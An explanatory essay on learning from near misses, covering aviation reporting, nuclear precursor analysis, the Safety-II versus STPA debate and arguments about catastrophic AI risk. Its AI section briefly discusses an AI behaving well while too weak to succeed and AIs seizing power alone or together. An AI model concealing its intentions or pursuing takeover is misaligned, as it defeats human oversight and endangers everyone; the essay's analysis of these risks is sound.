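The best-known voluntary scheme is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of an accident that followed a similar near miss. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in bad weather. Its crew misunderstood the approach instructions, descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which warned all its pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines. The nuclear industry had the same problem. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators at another plant had also misread the signals from a relief valve that had stuck open, but the lesson was not shared with other plants.

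Michal Tamuz, who also worked with March, described how NASA's system handles a report in a chapter of the National Academy of Engineering's 2004 volume *Understanding Accident Precursors*. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA manages it and a contractor does the daily work. NASA has no power to punish pilots, so they have less to fear from reporting a mistake to it.

The process starts when a pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker reports something that seemed unsafe. Reporting is voluntary, but flying schools teach students how to use the form, and the main pilots' union encourages its members to report. The system accepts almost any safety concern but excludes accidents, events that caused injury or damage, and deliberate violations such as sabotage.

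Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. If a pilot who may have broken a rule by accident files a report, the FAA can still take action but will not suspend the pilot's licence. This protection affects what pilots write. Some reports are brief factual notes, such as that the aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude, and the pilots who wrote them seem to want only the protection. Others explain in detail how a rule violation nearly caused an accident. Tamuz also found reports of dangerous events in which the pilot had broken no rule and had nothing to gain.

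The analysts are mostly retired pilots and controllers. They first pick out the reports that matter for safety and separate urgent hazards from events that need closer study. They can call the person who filed the report to ask for details, but they do not investigate the event themselves. They classify it under a detailed coding scheme so that similar events can be found later. The system removes the names of people and airlines to keep the reports out of disciplinary cases and lawsuits.

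After an accident, the analysts search the database for earlier near misses under similar conditions. After a serious near miss, they look for related events that might point to a cause, and suggest to the FAA what it should study or correct. They also warn the FAA about specific hazards at airports and control centres, and publish instructive cases in a newsletter called *Callback*. In one case, a pilot accelerating for take-off saw a shadow on the runway, cast by another aircraft landing immediately in front of him.

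The system can only advise the FAA and cannot order changes. In the case of the dangerous wake behind Boeing 757s, its findings did not reach the right officials until after several accidents. It also cannot measure how common a hazard is, because the number of reports depends partly on how willing people are to file them. The reports are valuable for what they describe. In 2022, for example, NASA published a summary of reports from flight training, many of them about close calls with other aircraft, as the pilots' association AOPA noted.

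Collecting reports from the whole country can help analysts find patterns in events that look like one-offs to individual airlines. But the airlines' names are removed, so nobody can use the data to correct a fault at a particular airline. American Airlines avoided this problem with its own scheme, in which managers, the pilots' union and the FAA examined reports together. They could retrain a pilot or rewrite a confusing procedure without waiting for anyone else. British Airways also began with an internal system. Other airlines adopted it and pooled their data, which gave them much of the benefit of both approaches.

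### Screening every flight

People can report only what they notice and consider worth mentioning, as shown by the silence of other crews before the Flight 191 crash. Airlines now also have data from onboard recorders, which log the aircraft's speed, height, position and control settings throughout the flight, whether or not the crew reports anything. After the aircraft lands, the airline loads the data into software that compares each flight with limits set by the airline's analysts.

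An airline might ask the software to flag every approach on which the aircraft loses more than 20 knots in ten seconds. Flight 191 lost 44. An analyst would check that a faulty sensor did not cause the flagged reading, then look for other flights with the same problem. One fast landing may mean little, but a cluster of them at one airport suggests a problem with the approach. The airline analyses the data only after the flight, so the results come too late to help the next aircraft in the queue, but the method is good at finding hazards that persist for weeks or months.

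The US version is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance. According to Stimpson and colleagues, 20 airlines had FAA-approved programmes by 2008. A 2001 rule bars the FAA from using the data to punish an airline unless someone has acted criminally or deliberately, and people looking for trends see only pooled, anonymous data. Participation is voluntary for airlines, but pilots at a participating airline do not choose which of their flights to include.

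Recorded data and voluntary reports make up for each other's weaknesses. The recorder shows that an aircraft came in too fast, and a pilot's report can explain why, for example that a controller had asked the crew to keep their speed up. The software also flags only the deviations that somebody thought to define. The panel wanted the FAA to analyse the reports and flight data together, along with the violations that airlines disclosed. Amalberti doubted that airlines would know what to do with so many deviations. One answer is to rank them by how close each came to causing an accident, and the nuclear industry has a method for doing that.

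### Putting a number on a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close each serious event at a nuclear plant came to damaging the reactor core. The programme uses probabilistic risk analysis, in which analysts break a plant down into its components and trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident. For each sequence, they estimate how often it would start and how likely each barrier is to fail.

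Nuclear operators, unlike pilots, have to report certain events by law. Analysts search these reports for failures that brought a plant closer to core damage and enter each one into the risk model. They set the probability of failure to 1 for whatever actually failed and use the normal failure rate for everything else. The model then gives the probability that the event would have ended in core damage.

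Take a plant that suddenly loses its normal supply of cooling water. Two backup pumps should start, but operators find the first one broken. The second starts and nothing worse happens. Tests show that a pump of this type fails 1 time in 100. If it had failed too, the operators could have tried to restore cooling by hand, and analysts estimate that they would fail 1 time in 10. The event therefore carried this risk of core damage:

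1 (the broken pump) × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

If the first pump had been in working order, with its usual failure rate of 1 in 100, the risk would have been 1 in 100,000. The broken pump made the event a hundred times more dangerous, though the reactor never lost cooling.

The method also works when nothing starts the sequence. Suppose a routine test shows that the first pump has been broken for 36 days, about a tenth of a year. If the plant loses its normal cooling once a year on average, there was roughly a 1 in 10 chance of losing it during that time. Multiplying this by the 1 in 1,000 above gives a risk of about 1 in 10,000, so a fault that went unnoticed and did no harm can count for a tenth as much as the dramatic event.

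The programme counts an event as a precursor if it carried, or added, at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of core damage. The threshold for a significant precursor is 1 in 1,000, so the first example would just qualify. Simpler definitions are possible, such as the complete failure of one safety system or the partial failure of two.

Any reporting threshold will lead to some mistakes. The National Academy of Engineering's committee warned that a high threshold can exclude dangerous events, especially unexpected ones, while a low one can overwhelm analysts with false alarms and convince staff that reporting is pointless. It recommended that even strict systems let people report a severe problem that fits no existing definition.

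The method's main advantage is that each part of the calculation is easier to estimate than the whole. A few hundred tests are enough to estimate roughly how often a pump fails to start, but nobody can run a reactor thousands of times to see how often a loss of cooling damages the core.

### Estimating accident frequency without accidents

Analysts can add up the same figures to estimate how often to expect accidents. If 1,000 events each carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, the expected number of such accidents is one, even if by luck none occurs. For example, analysts might examine 100 reactors over ten years, or 1,000 reactor-years, and find the following events.

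| Risk carried by each event | Number of events | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 | 0.004 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300 | 0.003 |
| Total | 345 | 0.012 |

Dividing 0.012 by 1,000 reactor-years gives about one core-damage accident in 83,000 reactor-years. We could learn much less from the accident record alone, because even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, the reactors would have about a 30 per cent chance of having no accident in the ten years.

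The most serious events contribute much of the total. In the example, 5 of the 345 events account for more than 40 per cent of it, and one more event with a risk of 1 in 100 would nearly double the estimate. The result therefore depends heavily on how well analysts have judged a few events.

Adding up the figures also makes sense only if they match actual accident rates, so that events rated at 1 in 1,000 end in an accident about once in every 1,000 cases. Satellite operators face a similar problem when they add up the collision probabilities of many close approaches. Morris, Hejduk and Newman warned in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that the total may not match the long-run number of collisions expected, because the standard formula for a single approach relies on a questionable hidden assumption.

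### When barriers fail together

The calculation for the broken pump assumed that the second pump was no more likely to fail than usual. That may be wrong. If a mechanic fitted the wrong part to the first pump, the same mechanic may have fitted it to the second.

Suppose that one in five breakdowns of the first pump has a cause that also disables the second. In the other four cases, the second pump still fails 1 time in 100. Its chance of failing when the first is broken is then 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.01), or about 21 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent used in the original calculation. The risk of core damage rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 48. A fire or a flood could have an even larger effect, because it might disable both pumps and keep the operators from restoring cooling by hand.

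If analysts ignore shared causes, their estimate will therefore be far too low. They can raise the second pump's failure rate to allow for these causes, but they need to know how often the two pumps fail together, and such failures are rare.

Precursor records can help correct the error. The National Academy of Engineering's committee noted that a risk model may wrongly treat two failures as independent, whereas records of real events do not depend on that assumption. If each pump fails in 1 test in 100 and the failures are independent, both should fail about once in 10,000 joint tests. With the shared cause described above, both would fail about 21 times. Analysts who found 21 joint failures would know that the model was wrong long before the plant had an accident. But they would need thousands of tests to see this clearly, and routine tests would not reveal a shared cause that appears only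 in an earthquake.

### A known path and measurable barriers

To call an event a near miss, an analyst must know which accident it nearly became. A broken pump counts as a precursor because engineers already know how a loss of cooling damages a reactor's core. Brooker (2005), in *Reducing mid-air collision risk in controlled airspace*, argued that hazards are judgements about what could have happened next, rather than facts that analysts find in the world. When two aircraft pass too close, everyone can imagine the collision, so they all make the same judgement. When the possible accident is unfamiliar, the event may not look dangerous to anyone.

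Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that airlines learn from near misses of a kind known to have caused accidents, as Claims Journal reported in *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015). Airlines may not learn from other near misses. If so, near misses do not fully replace accidents, because airlines learned from past accidents which near misses to take seriously.

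A defender of the method can reply that the list of known paths to an accident grows. The National Academy of Engineering's committee observed that a precursor sometimes reveals a type of failure that nobody had thought of, which analysts can then add to the risk model. The detailed study of single events that March and colleagues recommended is better suited to finding such failures than the nuclear method's arithmetic, which can rank an event only after somebody has worked out where it might have led.

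Estimating the failure rates is a separate difficulty, partly because people are harder to test than pumps and valves. The 1 in 10 chance that operators fail to restore cooling is a judgement about how they would act under stress in a situation most of them have never faced. Changing it to 1 in 2 would make the estimated risk from the event five times as high. A new technology may have no test history at all. The committee thought it might be impossible to define precisely which precursors people should report in a system that is new, immature or not yet analysed quantitatively.

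Without a known path and measured barriers, an analyst has to borrow a ratio of accidents to near misses from elsewhere. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses in the field of global risks*, a forum post, does this for global catastrophes such as nuclear war and epidemics. It assumes about one near miss a year and one catastrophe for every 100 near misses, which implies a risk of about 1 per cent a year. The multiplication is the same as in the earlier nuclear example, but no tests support the 1 in 100 ratio.

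Even in a mature industry, the method may miss the accidents that worried Amalberti most, in which no single part fails. In the nuclear example, a broken pump alerted the analysts. If every component had worn a little but still passed its test, the operators would have had nothing to report.

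## The view that safety should be learned from ordinary work or from analysis of the design

Erik Hollnagel and Nancy Leveson have each proposed a way to find dangers without waiting for even a small failure. Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist who once worked with Rasmussen, thinks organisations should study how people get ordinary work right. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks designers should work out how a system could become dangerous before anyone uses it. Both accept that accidents can happen when no single part has failed, but Leveson believes Hollnagel's approach would lead to accidents.

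### Safety-II and the 9,999 successes

Hollnagel calls the traditional approach *Safety-I*. It aims for as few things as possible to go wrong, so its followers look for the causes of failures and remove them or add barriers. His alternative, *Safety-II*, aims for as many things as possible to go right. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes his fuller definition, "the ability to succeed under varying conditions".

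He starts by arguing that when an activity fails once in 10,000 times, investigators and regulators spend nearly all their effort on that failure and very little on the 9,999 successes. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), a white paper from the agency that coordinates European air traffic, applies this argument to aviation. In 2012 airlines made 37.5 million flights and had 75 accidents, or one in every 500,000 flights. ICAO's figures for 2025 give almost the same rate, about one in 450,000. An airline industry that learned only from accidents would ignore more than 99.999 per cent of its flights.

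The ratio alone does not show that the successes are worth studying, because 9,999 identical successes might teach no more than one. Hollnagel therefore needs a second claim, that success and failure have the same origin. Procedures never fit every situation, so people constantly adjust their work to make up for a lack of time, staff or information. These adjustments nearly always help, but occasionally several combine to cause an accident. An investigator who looks only at the accident will find a broken rule and may not realise that staff break it every day without harm.

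Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) apply the argument to health care in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*. They distinguish "work as imagined" by the people who write procedures from "work as done". A clinical guideline on headache can run to fifty pages or more, and an emergency doctor who applied all of it to every patient with a headache would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force. To learn what keeps patients safe, managers would have to go to the wards and find out which rules staff follow, which they skip and what they do instead. Hollnagel and colleagues advise choosing what to study by how often it happens rather than how much harm it does, because small, frequent events are easier to understand and change.

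*Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) describes a hospital case that shows what a study of ordinary work can find. A patient did not receive a drug needed before surgery, and a conventional inquiry would have blamed the nurse. The analysts found that she had never given the drug before similar operations, and no patient had suffered. But this type of surgery was new to the hospital and did require the drug. The doctor and nurse did not discuss the drug when they handed over the patient, and the electronic record did not show whose job it was to give it. Everyone thought someone else was giving it, and no procedure required anyone to check.

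The nurse's routine had worked until the surgery changed, as Hollnagel would expect. Asking the nurses how they prepared patients might have revealed the gap before the first operation, but the hospital looked this closely only after the same thing had happened three times, and the analysts used Leveson's methods. The case shows that ordinary work can explain a failure, but not that an observer would have picked out this routine in advance from hundreds of harmless ones.

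Hollnagel's supporters have suggested that learning from ordinary work may be least useful in very safe systems. EUROCONTROL argued that whatever goes wrong has usually gone right many times before, but made an exception for "major disasters", which airlines and nuclear plants most need to prevent. Hollnagel and colleagues wrote that well-engineered systems such as aviation need few adjustments, but EUROCONTROL considered air traffic control too complex for anyone to prescribe the work in detail. If Hollnagel and colleagues are right, observers will find the fewest adjustments where accidents are rarest. Encouraging more adjustments would also conflict with Amalberti's claim that an industry cannot combine adaptability with ultra-safety.

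### Safety as a control problem

Leveson (2004) pointed out that a spacecraft may take ten years and up to a billion dollars to build, so engineers cannot rely on learning from its loss. She developed her approach from System Safety, a discipline that American defence engineers have used since the 1950s to find and remove hazards during design.

She treats an accident as a loss of control. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or a whole organisation, sends commands to a process and relies on feedback about the state of that process. If the feedback is wrong or incomplete, the controller can send a dangerous command even though every part is working. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, for example, its software prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust to slow down because its conditions for detecting a landing had not yet been met.

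Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Thomas (2019) presents it in four steps. A computer that controls train doors can serve as an example.

The analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, in this case death or injury. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. The doors might close on someone, they might open while the train is moving or away from a platform, or passengers might be unable to get out in an emergency.

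In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure. The computer sends "open" and "close" commands to the door motors, and it receives sensor readings that show whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether anyone is in the doorway.

The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA considers four possibilities, shown here for the "open" command.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Resulting hazard |
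|---|---|---|
| The computer does not give it | A fire breaks out on a stationary train and the doors stay shut | Passengers cannot get out |
| The computer gives it in the wrong situation | The doors open between stations | Passengers may fall out |
| The timing or order is wrong | The doors open just before the train stops | Passengers may fall out |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The doors stop halfway during an evacuation | Passengers cannot get out |

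Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that would lead to each unsafe command. Suppose the computer calculates the train's speed from the rotation of its wheels. On icy rails the wheels may lock and slide. The sensor correctly detects no rotation, the computer treats the train as stationary, and the doors open. The sensor, software and motors have all worked as specified, so a search for broken components would miss the problem. The designers could solve it by adding a second measure of speed that does not depend on the wheels.

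The analysis can also expose conflicts between safety requirements. If a fire breaks out while the train is moving, opening the doors could kill passengers and keeping them shut could trap them. Neither is safe, so the designers need another solution, such as letting people walk through to the next carriage.

The number of situations to check doubles with each yes-or-no fact added. Three facts (whether the train is moving, is at a platform or has an emergency) give eight combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Starting from the hazards helps because analysts can ignore any combination that doesn't lead to one.

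Unlike the nuclear precursor method, STPA needs no failure rates, so engineers can use it on technology with no test history, and perhaps on kinds of disaster that have never happened. But it produces a list of scenarios without probabilities, so the designers must judge which ones matter most. It also cannot find the causes of a hazard that nobody thought to list.

Leveson accepts the lack of numbers because she distrusts probability estimates. In *Safety III* (2020), she argued that these usually rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as that failures are independent and testing is perfect. She added that few experiments have checked their accuracy, and the results have not been encouraging.

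### "A giant step backward"

The 2020 paper is mainly an attack on Hollnagel. Leveson wrote that, after 40 years in safety engineering, she did not recognise Safety-I. In her account, engineers have tried to design hazards out of their products for at least a century, and accident investigation has been only a small part of their work. She called Safety-I a straw man and Safety-II "a giant step backward", especially if it takes money and attention away from methods that work.

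One of her objections is that "going right" is too vague to define safety. A chemical plant can meet its production target and pollute the surrounding area on the same day. Meeting the target counts as going right by one standard, but it doesn't make anyone safer. Engineers avoid this problem by specifying the losses and hazards in advance.

She also argued that people can learn the wrong lesson from success. In her imagined example, a husband always fills the car's tank before coming home, so his wife never checks the fuel gauge. When something unusual happens and he does not fill it, she is stranded far from a petrol station. The same can happen with a dangerous shortcut. If it causes an accident once in 10,000 uses, a team that takes it 1,000 times still has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no accident, in which case the team will probably conclude that the shortcut is safe.

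Leveson's other main concern was that Safety-II relies too heavily on front-line staff. People can rescue a situation only if the design gives them timely information and the means to act. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded basement electrical equipment that the operators needed, so no amount of skill would have been enough. She warned that managers who expect staff to be resilient in such conditions will end up blaming them for accidents.

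Hollnagel and colleagues had answered part of this criticism in 2015, five years before Leveson made it. They called Safety-I and Safety-II complementary, said that familiar methods could still deal with most harmful events, and urged organisations to stay alert to the possibility of failure. An observer who follows this advice would record that the shortcut worked, but would also ask why the team needed it and what would happen if conditions changed. Leveson found this combination puzzling, because Hollnagel had spent some 200 pages attacking existing practices before recommending that people continue them.

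Her claim that Safety-I does not exist is too strong, since she acknowledged that engineers usually explain accidents as chains of failures, as Hollnagel said, and that much of the safety effort in health care had gone into investigating harm after the event. Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, took a position between hers and Hollnagel's, arguing that health care should not dismiss Safety-I just because people often apply it without the systems thinking that inspired it.

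Leveson wrote that engineers learn almost entirely from what goes wrong, because a design rests on assumptions and people may discover that an assumption is false only when the system fails. STPA can reduce the number of failures an industry needs to learn from, but by her own account it cannot replace them completely. If Amalberti is right that very safe systems run out of instructive accidents, that is a problem for Leveson's approach too, because engineers lose some of their best evidence.

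### What would count as success

Safety-II appeals to Hollnagel partly because it gives safety managers something to measure. Hollnagel (2017) argued in a set of slides that if safety is a "non-event", nobody can observe or measure it. EUROCONTROL noted that European plans called for a tenfold improvement in air traffic safety. It asked how anyone could demonstrate this by counting the few things that go wrong, and proposed counting the things that go right instead.

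Safety-II, the approach of learning from what goes right, does not help in a very safe system if "going right" only means avoiding an accident. By ICAO's count, 99.99978 per cent of flights in 2025 had no accident. Halving the number of accidents would raise this to 99.99989 per cent. These percentages give the same information as the accident rate but are harder to read. Safety-II needs a measure of how well people cope, such as how often a crew has to improvise because a procedure does not fit. EUROCONTROL admitted that few categories existed for describing work that goes right.

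Leveson judges safety by whether designers have eliminated or controlled each hazard on the list, rather than by counting events. One accidental nuclear explosion would be a catastrophe, she wrote, and nobody would call a system safe because it had caused one and not two. Inspectors can check the designers' work before any accident happens. On the train, they could test whether the doors stay shut when the wheels lock. During operation, audits should check whether the designers' assumptions still hold. But a system could pass every check and still be vulnerable to a hazard that nobody had thought to list.

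### The evidence so far

Leveson's best evidence is the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which aims to ensure that a submarine can control and recover from flooding. The Navy had been losing a submarine about every two or three years in peacetime. It created the programme only after the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, and according to Leveson it had lost no submarine in the programme by 2020. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 20 or more in those 57 years, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The improvement may still be partly due to better submarines and other changes in the Navy. SUBSAFE also began decades before STPA existed and relies heavily on certification, audits and training, so its record supports the wider engineering tradition rather than STPA itself.

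The evidence for STPA is mostly about how many dangers it finds. Leveson (2003) reported that an STPA analysis was more complete than a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through combinations of failures. Japan's space agency later tried STPA on an uncrewed spacecraft and found everything in the existing fault tree, plus further scenarios involving design flaws and software errors. These results are encouraging, but Leveson invented the method and so is not an impartial judge of it, and finding more scenarios does not necessarily prevent more accidents.

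There is even less evidence for Safety-II. Hollnagel and colleagues presented no field trial in their white paper, and Leveson complained that Hollnagel's books contain almost no examples. Aven (2022) observed in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* that the literature on all three approaches contains little about risk.

Leveson held her view just as firmly in a 2026 paper, which proposes a systems approach to health care. She would rather have tubes that cannot physically fit the wrong connector than a rule telling nurses to be careful. She also extends her criticism to the high-reliability organisation model, claiming that some of its most devoted followers had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years. She cites the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but both involved BP, so they are weak evidence about the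 model in general.

The two approaches overlap in practice. Leveson wants organisations to collect extensive data during normal operation to detect when a design assumption no longer holds, which requires someone to watch ordinary work. To compare the approaches directly, researchers could take systems that later had accidents, give one team the original designs and another team records of routine work from before the accident, and see which team identifies the danger. Neither team should know what happened, and the researchers would also have to include systems that never had an accident, to measure how many false alarms each approach raises.

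## The view that catastrophic AI risk leaves no room to learn from accidents

Airlines and nuclear operators became safe over decades as people studied their accidents. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that the developers of advanced artificial intelligence cannot count on learning this way, because the first disaster could leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Their concern is catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI systems cause harm on a societal scale, up to human extinction. They therefore think AI needs to be roughly as safe as air travel before its developers have decades of experience to learn from.

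### The argument and its origins

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The worst AI failures could be irreversible. They could kill everyone, or leave people permanently unable to regain control.
2. People can learn from accidents only if at least one accident of the relevant kind leaves them able to investigate it and change course.
3. Developers therefore have to establish that a system is safe before they build one that could fail in this way.

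Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, made this argument before modern AI, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. Car theft harms one person, who can recover. An existential risk threatens all of humanity, and the outcome would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Bostrom thought that people's attitudes to danger came from disasters that had happened many times and left survivors, such as epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents. He called the usual approach of seeing what happens and learning from it "unworkable" for existential risks. One of his examples was a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, whose makers give it the wrong goal. When asked to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system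 into a calculating machine and kills the person who asked in the process.

Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk was the atomic bomb test of 1945. Some of the scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not safely find out by trying, so they had to calculate. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports that the team kept checking the calculations until the day of the test. We now know that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to act on what they know at the time. The paper argues that AI has no theory comparable to the one the physicists used for their calculations, and that even its developers do not understand how it works inside.

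Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote in *The Precipice* that humanity lacks the foresight to avoid mistakes "from which we could never recover" (the blog post *Ord on the precipice that faces us* reproduces the passage). In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), he said that trial and error works only while people still feel the effects of the last error, which may be for a couple of election cycles or sometimes for generations. A once-in-a-century disaster may therefore teach later generations little, even if nearly everyone survives it.

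### Yudkowsky's one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the argument to superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compared AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a larger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

Yudkowsky gave a fuller account in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Much of it is about space probes, which engineers cannot reach after launch. NASA lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted.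 NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but a vacuum chamber on Earth could not reproduce 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

The Viking 1 lander was better prepared for mistakes, because its engineers could send it new software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a fix. Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that a means of correcting errors can itself fail, leaving mistakes once again impossible to correct.

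He accepts that experiments on today's AI are useful. But an experiment is safe only if the AI being tested is too weak to kill everyone, and that weakness also makes it different from the dangerous case. Lending people ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because they can work out when it would pay to steal. An AI that understood its own position could likewise behave well for as long as it was too weak to succeed.

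These examples show how hard it is to get something right the first time, but they are all failures. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book describes reactor and spacecraft accidents but not the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that came home. The review concedes that focusing on failures would make sense if there were a single threshold beyond which any failure is fatal, but argues that experience with AI so far does not suggest one. That experience is weak evidence either way, since people on Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder would notice nothing unusual until they reached the top. The examples also differ from extinction in that NASA survived the loss of Mars Observer and could use what it learned on later missions.

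### Can smaller failures teach enough?

The two premises don't imply that a disaster is likely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this with a bottle of water in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*. Someone who takes a sip can't learn from the mistake if the water contains a deadly poison, but nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things, such as landing on the Moon, on the first attempt after practising in safer conditions similar enough to the real ones.

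Anyone who thinks disaster is likely must therefore also assume that tests and smaller failures will not teach developers enough about the dangerous case. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had accused Yudkowsky of treating "you have one try" as if it meant "you can learn nothing beforehand". In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 post, several readers replied that he had always asked whether people would learn enough, and others pointed out that the post gives no way to measure how much is enough. Supporters of iterative deployment, which means releasing AI in steps so that developers can learn from the failures of each step before the next, are more hopeful. They also expect warning shots, which are limited failures that reveal a larger danger in time to act on it.

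Carlsmith also questions whether the fatal situation has to arise at all. It would begin when AI systems became able to take over the world if they tried, and he distinguishes several ways this could happen:

- A single AI could succeed alone. Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure this never becomes possible, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system.
- Several AIs could succeed by working together. This is harder to prevent, because people may need some powerful AIs to defend them against others. Cutting off the channels through which AIs could coordinate might help.
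- Many AIs could seize power separately, without any plan. If they did so within a few days, people might be overwhelmed. If the attempts came months apart, people would have time to stop one before the next began.

Premise 1 is therefore partly a claim about how people will arrange the world around AI. If power were spread more widely, people might recover from a failure that would be irreversible if one system controlled everything.

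One reader of Yudkowsky's post described this as a problem of control, in terms Leveson would recognise. Disaster follows when a system goes off course faster than its controllers can notice and correct it. Viking's controllers could no longer send it commands, and Mars Observer had no sensor to show the vapour building up. Engineers can do more with this description than with one based on the number of tries, because they can add sensors, slow a process down or protect the means of correction.

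### What AI researchers borrow from safety science

Hendrycks and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety, draw a more mixed conclusion from the experience of hazardous industries. They note the saying that aviation's rules are "written in blood" and want AI regulators to write theirs before a catastrophe. But they expect accidents, because people cannot foresee every interaction in a complex system. They advise developers to study near misses, release new systems slowly and concentrate on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes.

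Proponents of this view cite a small accident at OpenAI. Researchers were training a model to give helpful, uplifting answers, and while tidying the code they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The training then encouraged what it should have discouraged, and overnight the model began to produce hate-filled and sexually explicit text. The cause was simple and the harm was small, so the researchers could learn from it. If the same mistake occurred in a system able to take over the world, it would be just as easy to understand, but there might be no survivors to learn from it.

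*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) makes perhaps the most explicit recent case for learning from near misses in AI. It argues that waiting for severe failures before changing the controls is "both inefficient and unsafe", especially where risks are spread out and develop over time. It recommends that companies make near misses easy to report, protect the channels through which staff raise concerns, and turn the reports into new tests, design changes and guidance for operators.

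The 2026 paper objects to learning from disasters because severe failures are a slow and dangerous way to learn, whereas Bostrom objected because there might be no survivors to learn from them. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, the paper draws on the high-reliability model, which Amalberti keeps separate from the ultra-safe one, so neither work gives a reason to put AI in the same class as airlines.

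### Three meanings of "crashes teach nothing"

People who say that an industry can't learn from its crashes may mean any of three things.

| Why a crash teaches little | Whose argument | Example | What could still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are too few to count | Amalberti | Four fatal airline accidents in 2025, by ICAO's figures | Combining data from many years |
| They are too unlike one another | Amalberti | A crash after every part has worn a little and none has failed | Studying each crash in depth |
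| Nobody is left to learn | Bostrom | A superintelligence with the wrong goal | Experiments and analysis beforehand |

Both of Amalberti's reasons result from an industry's success in preventing accidents. Investigators can still examine the few that happen, and the industry would learn more if there were more of them. Bostrom's reason applies to an industry that has never had an accident. It would hold even if every such disaster had the same obvious cause, because after the first there would be no second disaster to prevent.

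AI as a whole has had enough failures to study. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 events in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Amalberti's conclusion about the limits of learning from accidents depends on a long record of very few accidents, so it does not support the claim that AI companies cannot learn from them.

People could survive some disasters and learn from them, but the harm would be far too great to accept for the sake of the lesson. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 per cent of the world's population but humanity could eventually recover. They reserve the claim that learning from failure is impossible "by definition" for existential risks. If an AI disaster killed 800 million people, investigators might well find the cause and prevent another. The objection to learning this way is moral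 and resembles Rasmussen's view of nuclear meltdowns. The claim that AI leaves no room to learn from accidents can therefore mean that people could not learn from the first disaster, or that they should not be willing to accept such a disaster in order to learn. The second meaning covers many more disasters and does not depend on the belief that AI could cause human extinction.

### Required safety and achieved safety

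Calling AI an ultra-safe system would confuse its *achieved safety*, the accident rate in its record, with its *required safety*, the rate it would need given the stakes. "Ultra-safe" describes a record, so AI could not appear in Amalberti's ranking of industries without a long history of exposures and accidents. Nobody has settled what would count as an exposure, which could be a conversation, a day's work by an AI agent or the training of a new model.

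A system that needs to be very safe may not be, as was the case with the US Navy's submarines before the SUBSAFE programme. Saying that AI must be as safe as aviation therefore sets a target without specifying how far AI is from reaching it.

Amalberti's warnings about adding more rules and incident reports apply to industries that are already very safe. An industry with a poor or unknown safety record still has a great deal to gain from both. Someone who confused how safe AI needs to be with how safe it already is would advise companies to give up these measures when they are most useful.

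Regulators in other fields already work with required levels of safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nuclear regulators set numerical limits on risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration considers how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely the malfunction is to harm the patient and how many patients are exposed. For an AI disaster, there is no agreed figure for the likelihood of failure.

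### How unlikely would a billion deaths have to be?

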